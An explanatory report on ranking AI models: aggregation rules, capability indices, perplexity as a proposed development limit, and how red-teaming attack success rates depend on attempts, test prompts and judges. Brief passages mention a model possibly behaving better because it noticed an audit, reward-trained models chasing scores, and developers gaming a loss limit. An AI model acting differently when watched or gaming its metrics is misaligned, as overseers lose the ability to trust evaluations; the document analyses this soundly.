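- Copeland compares the models in pairs. A model wins a pair if it is ahead on more tasks, and its score is its wins minus its losses.
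- Kemeny looks for the overall order that reverses the fewest pairs, added up over all the tasks. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) uses it to choose a model for reading medical reports.

Kemeny is hard to compute for long lists, because even ten models have 3,628,800 possible orders.

Adding a model can also change a ranking by mean rank, though not in the same way as with min-max. Model D leaves A and B tied. But a model that scored 70 on task 1 and 7 on task 2 would push A down to third on task 2, behind B and the new model, so B would lead with a mean rank of 1.5 to A's 2.

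Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in the public evaluation suite HELM, using its version of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but ranked between those two on speed. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

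### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Comparing the models in pairs by majority avoids such flips, because a third model has no bearing on who wins a pair. But the results may not form a ranking at all. On formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Short output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
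| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the three models agrees with all of these majority results.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinal rule escapes every problem of this sort. With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

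- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete order without cycles.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The theorem doesn't make every ranking built from many tasks arbitrary, though people sometimes read it that way. As *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains, the theorem guarantees that each rule fails on some set of rankings. It does not establish how often such sets occur. Gordienko and colleagues argue that the first condition is unreasonable for benchmarks because real measures are related to each other. Across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures in HELM, majority comparisons gave a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64%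 for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, and 80.84% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Most of the combinations had only three to five models, which makes cycles less likely. In another collection, OpenML, majority comparisons gave a consistent order on only 40 of 80 datasets.

The theorem does not cover cardinal rules, which use the size of the differences between scores. If whoever compiles the ranking divides one score by 100 and the other by 10, adding D cannot change the order of A and B, but someone has to defend the exchange rate this sets between the two scores. Min-max scaling also uses the size of the differences, but it takes its scale from the models in the table, so adding a model can change the order of the others.

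Whoever compiles a ranking can also leave some pairs unordered. In the example, a partial ranking would place A and B above C, because both beat it on both tasks, but would not order A and B. For a buyer who cares mainly about task 2, this is more useful than a tie at 1.5 because it prompts them to check the separate scores.

### The same code under two scoring rules

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined a real case with cardinal rules. GSO and SWE-fficiency are benchmarks that ask agents to make existing software run faster, and both compare the result with an expert's improvement. GSO counts the tasks on which the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency gives each task a ratio *r*, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, and combines the *N* ratios with a harmonic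 mean:

*N* / (sum of 1/*r* over all tasks), where any *r* below 0.001 counts as 0.001

In SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, a task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals, and a task at the 0.001 floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hit the floor on the last would score 498/1,497, or about 0.33. An agent that reached a third of the expert's speedup on every task would get about the same score. GSO's rule would give the first agent 99.8% and the second 0%.

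Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. GPT-5, for example, is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. The scoring rules may not be the only cause, because the benchmarks also contain different tasks. To isolate the effect of scoring, Chen and colleagues rescored the same agent outputs. Applying GSO's rule to both benchmarks reduced the number of pairs ordered differently from 9 to 6, but applying SWE-fficiency's rule to both raised it to 11. Using the same rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the rankings will agree, particularly if that rule lets a few tasks dominate the score.

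The clearest evidence comes from within SWE-fficiency, where the researchers could hold the tasks and outputs fixed. Under the official rule, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of each submission's sum. Raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that a failed task adds at most 2 to the sum, reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs of submissions and moved Claude Opus 4.5 from first to third. Chen and colleagues do not claim that 0.5 is the right floor. Someone who runs an agent unsupervised may well want a severe penalty for rare disasters, while someone who checks every change may care more about the typical task.

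### How often the method matters

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recomputed the ranking of more than 50 models on different selections of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. Leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero, so this is a harsher test than changing the formula. They also found that the mean and the median ranked agents differently on 46 Atari games. Agents beat humans by such large factors on a few of these games that those games dominate the mean.

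In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the mean with a Borda count, as a quick approximation to Kemeny. Their results suggest that the switch often changes little. On a scale where 1 means identical orders, agreement between the two rankings was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, 0.91 on SuperGLUE, and 0.82 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The top system was the same under both methods on all three benchmarks. There were larger shifts lower down, where the system ranked third on XTREME by the mean was sixth by Borda count.

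When Colombo and colleagues combined results for individual texts, scored with many different measures of writing quality, agreement between the mean and their preferred rank method fell to between 0.01 and 0.52 on nine datasets. On eight of the nine, the mean and two versions of the rank method produced three different winners.

In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tested eight voting rules and found less agreement on GLUE than Colombo and colleagues had. The mean and the Borda count chose the same top seven, but their full rankings agreed at only 0.41. The difference between the studies may partly reflect the choice of systems, since Rofin and colleagues used 30 instead of 105, and a list with many clearly weak systems is easier to order consistently. The human baseline rose 13 places to second under plurality because people had the best score on several tasks. A claim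 that models had overtaken humans on GLUE therefore depended partly on using the mean.

Rofin and colleagues also counted how often adding a system changed the order of those already on the list. As they built up the GLUE list one system at a time, this happened about 8 times per run with the Borda count, 2.8 times with Copeland and never with the raw mean. Plurality had about 5 changes, but it left 25 of the 30 systems tied, so there were few orderings that could change.

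In a more recent check, reweighting the measures changed the ranking little. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by averaging nine rescaled measures. A language model acting as judge produces six of them, so its scores carry two-thirds of the weight. Giving the six judged measures and the other three equal weight as groups raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.788 to 0.826, but agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.974.

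## Can one index stand for a model's capability?

The method of combining scores matters less when the tests agree, and tests of language models often do. A model that is good at science questions is usually good at coding too. In cybersecurity, one statistical component explains 95% of the variance in benchmark scores. When scores rise and fall together, one number carries much of the information in a long table. A buyer who can choose only one model also needs some way to turn that table into a decision.

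An index can also remain in use after its benchmarks have become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. No single test can distinguish between current models and also give GPT-3 a score above zero, so comparing models over many years requires linking different tests together.

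### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It treats models like students who sat different exams. A model earns a high value by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. That sounds circular, but a statistical model can estimate both at once:

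expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score rises almost linearly around that point and flattens near 0% and 100%.

Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, both with *a* = 0.1:

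| | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 88% | 50% |
| Model Y | not run | 73% |
| Model Z | 95% | not run |

X scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it about 20 points above that test's difficulty, and 50% on the hard test, which puts it level with that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore about 20 points harder. Y's 73% on the hard test puts it about 10 points above X, and Z's 95% on the easy test puts it about 9.5 points above X. Y therefore ranks just above Z, although they took no test in common and Z has the higher percentage.

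The comparison depends entirely on X, the only link between the tests. It is also sensitive to small changes in scores near the top of a test. If Z had scored 96%, it would be about 12 points above X and would beat Y. A few errors in the answer key could easily shift a score by one percentage point, which at that level moves the index about six times as far as it would around 50%.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to get a range of plausible values for each model. These ranges can be wide. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI published an ECI of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

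Benchmark scores alone cannot determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a scale, and it does so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Averaging with fixed weights

Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its Intelligence Index in advance rather than estimating them from model results. Version 5.0.1 groups nine evaluations into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and gives each group a quarter of the weight. A new model therefore cannot change how much one test counts relative to another. In the ECI, a new result can shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and with it the scores of older models.

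An average can hide large differences between categories. Mistral Large 4 has a total score of 26.0, but Raschka lists category scores from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. A buyer who wants help with chemistry or slides couldn't see this difference from the total alone.

A one-point lead on the Intelligence Index can come from a one-point lead in each of the four categories or a four-point lead in a single category. One point on the ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in test scores. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. On a benchmark with the slope in the example above, a model with a 3-point lead is expected to score 57% when the other model scores 50%, or 96.2% when the other scores 95%. Between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025,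 one ECI point corresponded to roughly three weeks of progress.

Intelligence Index scores also change with the version of the index. On 31 May 2026, LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the leaderboard, showed Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 and GPT-5.5 at 60 on version 4.0. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis released version 4.1, on which they scored 56 and 55. Neither model had got worse, and the gap between them was still one point. In August Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade answers and updated one benchmark, and scores rose slightly. The difference between a May score and a November score therefore includes the effects of these changes as well as progress.

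### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 the same two models compared differently on the two indices. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, and on 17 November reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. On the same day Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second behind Fable, which had topped its index at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

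These results don't conflict. A fixed-weight average will rank one model above another even when their scores barely differ, while the ECI's intervals can easily be wider than the gap between two leading models. Fable's lead on the Intelligence Index also depended on its maximum effort setting. Both indices support the conclusion that these two were the strongest publicly available models either organization had ranked by that date, but not that Fable is better for everything.

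For some jobs the order reverses. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on a set of legal assignments, at about a sixth of the cost. OpenAI is comparing its own model with a rival's, but a law firm would learn more from checking this claim than from either index.

Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, on which Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and Astra 176.4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the 3-point lead may come partly from the setup. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones, because it uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and few results link them to the public data. The difference between Fable's 179.4 and Epoch AI's 174 therefore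 doesn't show a five-point gain.

### Points without a natural unit

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a unit of AI capability that always represents the same improvement, which is a problem for the ECI even if every score in it is right. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where assumptions in the statistical model determine how far apart two scores are.

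Suppose three models, released a year apart, have index values of 130, 140 and 150. Progress looks steady, and the middle model is halfway between the others. But suppose the longest tasks they can do take a person 1, 4 and 16 hours. Measured in hours, progress is speeding up sharply, and the middle model is only a fifth of the way from the first to the last. Both scales put the models in the same order, but the pace of progress and the position of the middle model depend on which scale is used.

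Real estimates differ in this way too. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Some of the difference must come from the data, since the two measures cover different tasks. But Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for a trend, because that makes progress roughly linear. Without the logarithm, the ordinary exponential growth before 2024 would have looked like an acceleration.

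The same caution applies to a METR investigation at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. Thezvi says that with public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once and then resumed advancing at the old rate. The confidence interval reflects noise in the data, but a different scale could move the whole interval up or down.

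Defenders of the ECI can reply that there is a reason for its scale. If the formula fits, a one-point gain multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. Researchers can test this against new results, and a scale that stretched the upper end would need a more complicated formula to describe the same scores. This makes the points useful for forecasting benchmark scores, though it doesn't show that equal steps are equally important to anyone.

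Some claims avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change either duration. For the same reason, "lab B reached this level four months after lab A" is a safer statement than "lab B is six points behind", provided noise doesn't obscure the order.

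Another reply is to use a scale with a unit people already understand, such as METR's human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how this lets METR combine three very different sets of tasks, from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert a full day. The problem of equal steps remains, because even though an hour is the same length everywhere on the scale, one still has to decide whether going from 1 to 2 hours is as big a step in capability as going from 8 to 9 or from 8 to 16.

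A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. If Naam is right, the label "a 16-hour model" applies only to tasks of that kind, and a manager who reads it as two days of an employee's work will overestimate what the model can do.

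Money is another candidate, since dollars have a true zero and equal steps. According to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The essay objects that this makes intelligence a quantity "by fiat", because economic value changes with demand while the model stays the same. This is a good objection to using profit to measure intelligence, but a weaker one to comparing how much two models save a buyer on the same job, because the buyer wants to know the savings.

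### Perplexity as a speed limit

The choice of yardstick became a policy question on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring general capability by perplexity and using it to limit AI development. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Testers then give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens,

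log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower values of this quantity, also called pretraining loss, are better. A value of 0.99 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety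 Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

Perplexity is attractive because it doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. But it also has the unit problem. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if that minimum is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30. OpenAI acknowledges this and expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

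*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ECI shows no acceleration of that size. METR researchers later suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes that explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

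### Why per-token figures don't compare

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 bytes, so the logarithms in the formula sum to −200 for both. One model splits the passage into 250 tokens and gets 200/250 = 0.80. The other splits it into 200 longer tokens and gets 200/200 = 1.00. The second model's score looks worse, although both models predicted the passage equally well.

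Dividing by the number of bytes removes the difference. The usual unit is bits per byte:

total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2) = 200 / (1,000 × 0.693) = 0.29 for both models

This corrects for differences in tokens but not for differences in the test text. OpenAI tests on its own codebase, and code can be easier to predict than a novel because it repeats fixed phrases and names. A fair comparison also requires testing the models on the same text, one that none of them saw in training.

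Microsoft made such a comparison when its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Suleyman's explanation that the two numbers are comparable because Microsoft splits text the way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. The article also mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in the company's method of splitting text from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the newer method produced longer tokens, the curve would understate the progress between those models.

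Anthropic published Claude's loss curve on 4 December. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on that curve, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. The difference in loss therefore doesn't mean that Claude is three times as good at prediction.

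### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The main drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. The figures that 机器之心 gives from Kaplan's article show how much that can matter:

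| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is strong evidence because it depends only on their order, which rescaling either column would not change. It assumes that Anthropic's index ranks the two correctly, but a 12-point gap is large compared with the intervals Epoch AI publishes. OpenAI had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. The table adds the size of the effect, which is 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI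 Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse to stay within a limit, for instance by changing the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To lower its ECI score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which an auditor has a better chance of catching.

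The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan considers this more dangerous because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. The evidence for this objection is weaker, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. In Anthropic's automated audits, the misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of the four. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it noticed the audit.

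Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies and have developers wait some days before using a new model for their own research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two companies disagree more about how much should depend on perplexity than about whether to use it.

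## When does a lower attack or violation rate mean a safer model?

To show that a model is safe, developers and outside testers usually report how often it fails. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do something it should refuse. They then publish an attack success rate, which is normally the share of harmful goals they achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. A violation rate is similar but may also cover ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. Comparing two of these percentages looks simpler than comparing points on a capability index because it takes no weights or rescaling.

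Attack success rates, like the survival rates that Chouldechova and colleagues use as an illustration, can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. Testers have to state what counts as a success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. The rates also have to be valid measurements, which depends on whether the test requests represent those goals and whether the judge can recognise a success. The researchers argue that many conclusions about safety rest on comparisons that fail one of these two requirements.

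### The number of attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a per-attempt success rate of *p* = 2%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 18% for 10 attempts and 64% for 50, even though the model is the same.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on the same Llama 2 model. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two methods had different numbers of tries. The new method had 392 tries at each goal, from which a scoring program picked the most promising answer, while the established method had one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which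 method is better. A fairer test would have given both methods 392 tries.

It is tempting to correct for this by putting the published rate into the formula, but the formula works for a single goal, not for an average over many goals. Take two invented models that testers try with the same 100 goals:

| | Chance of success per attempt | Rate with 1 attempt | Rate with 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
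| Model X | 2% for every goal | 2% | 64% |
| Model Y | 100% for 10 goals, 0% for the other 90 | 10% | 10% |

X looks five times as safe as Y with one attempt per goal, but Y looks more than six times as safe as X with 50. X is the better choice against people who ask once and give up, and Y is better against people who keep trying, unless the ten goals Y is weak on are the most harmful ones.

Experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues show the same effect in real models. They tested two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings, and for most of these the average single-attempt rate stayed near 20%. The share of goals achieved at least once in 49 attempts still varied a lot, because some settings raised many goals from almost no chance of success to a small one. The researchers also repeated 160 requests 50 times each without any special attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at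 least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of attack methods may come from repeated attempts.

A single competition can also produce very different rates. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in a competition organised by the AI security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The article also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must have a different denominator. In a selected set of attacks, between 20% and 60% worked on the first try, depending on the model, and nearly all worked within ten tries. Every agent failed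 at least once in every category of misbehaviour, so a newspaper could accurately report either that 3% of attacks succeeded or that 100% of agents failed.

Benchmarks with the same name can differ in this way too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that the original HarmBench used 16 attack methods on its harmful requests, whereas the HELM Safety leaderboard gives the requests to the model directly and uses a different judge. A low failure rate on the HELM version shows that a model refuses harmful requests when asked directly, but it may still comply under attack.

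Two models can sometimes be ranked even if testers made more attempts against one than the other. If the model that faced more attempts still has the lower rate, with the same goals, methods and judge, it would also have the lower rate with equal attempts, because the extra attempts put it at a disadvantage. The size of its lead with equal attempts is unknown.

### Harmful requests that were harmless

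A low rate indicates a safer model only if the model should have refused the test requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to be harmful, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of large AI companies. When asked once, in plain form, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall and with 80% to 94% in some categories. These rates are less alarming than they look, because Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were not dangerous. The adult content category, for example, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

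In the political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. But a model that refused only the one clear violation would have an attack success rate of 90%. A model could get a lower rate only by refusing harmless or debatable requests, so a lower rate on this test may indicate an overcautious model rather than a safer one.

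### How judges' mistakes change a rate

Testers rarely read every answer themselves, and usually leave the verdict to a program or another language model. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the rate that testers should expect to measure is

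*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally safe, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Working backwards through the formula gives these counts per 100 answers:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
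| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |
| Mistakes by the judge | 12 + 8 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but on A it mostly misses harmful answers and on B it mostly raises false alarms. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. If testers know *t* and *f* for each system, they can solve for the true rate:

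*a* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for B. To estimate *t* and *f*, people have to check a sample of answers from each system and agree on what counts as harmful.

When real failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the measured rate will be about 3.9%. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 3.4%, so a large improvement looks small.

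Judges treat some models differently from others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook an unusual safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. They also used two judges to score an attack on two other Claude models. A set of fixed rules gave the attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for every model tested, which they say researchers rarely do. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* at least warns that judge errors, the choice of prompts and varying answers to the same prompt give its safety results "substantial uncertainty".

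### What zero failures can show

A model can pass every test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and 300 tests, that is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore rule out failure rates much above 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate near 1%. In general, if there are no failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

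*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old statistical rule to AI safety tests. The middle rows below correspond to the AdvBench benchmark, which has 520 prompts, and a version of SafetyBench with 2,100.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
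| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

Kaur does not conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. For a test of a given size, though, the rarer a failure is, the less evidence its absence provides. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is almost no help.

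Ranking two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would have a 23% chance. If one model has no failures on a test of that size and another has two or three, their order could easily be due to chance.

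These calculations assume independent tests, and real prompts often come in families of near-copies. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the average size of a family and *r* is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The problem is worse when an expert attacker adapts each message to the last reply. Kaur counts such a campaign as one test, even if it contains a hundred messages.

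Testers also need to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reports that 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, led to a harmful answer. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful answer was enough to count against a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, so the rate per answer was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

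A limit on the failure rate also applies only to requests like those in the test. A model could pass every test and still fail on most requests of a kind the testers left out. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts looked much more like each other than like ordinary use. This comparison does not show how well the prompts represent real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

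A test from July 2026 shows that finding no successful attacks can be informative under good conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as a success only if it got the model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological or cyber threats. The attacks succeeded 448 times against Grok 4.5, 249 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and never against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

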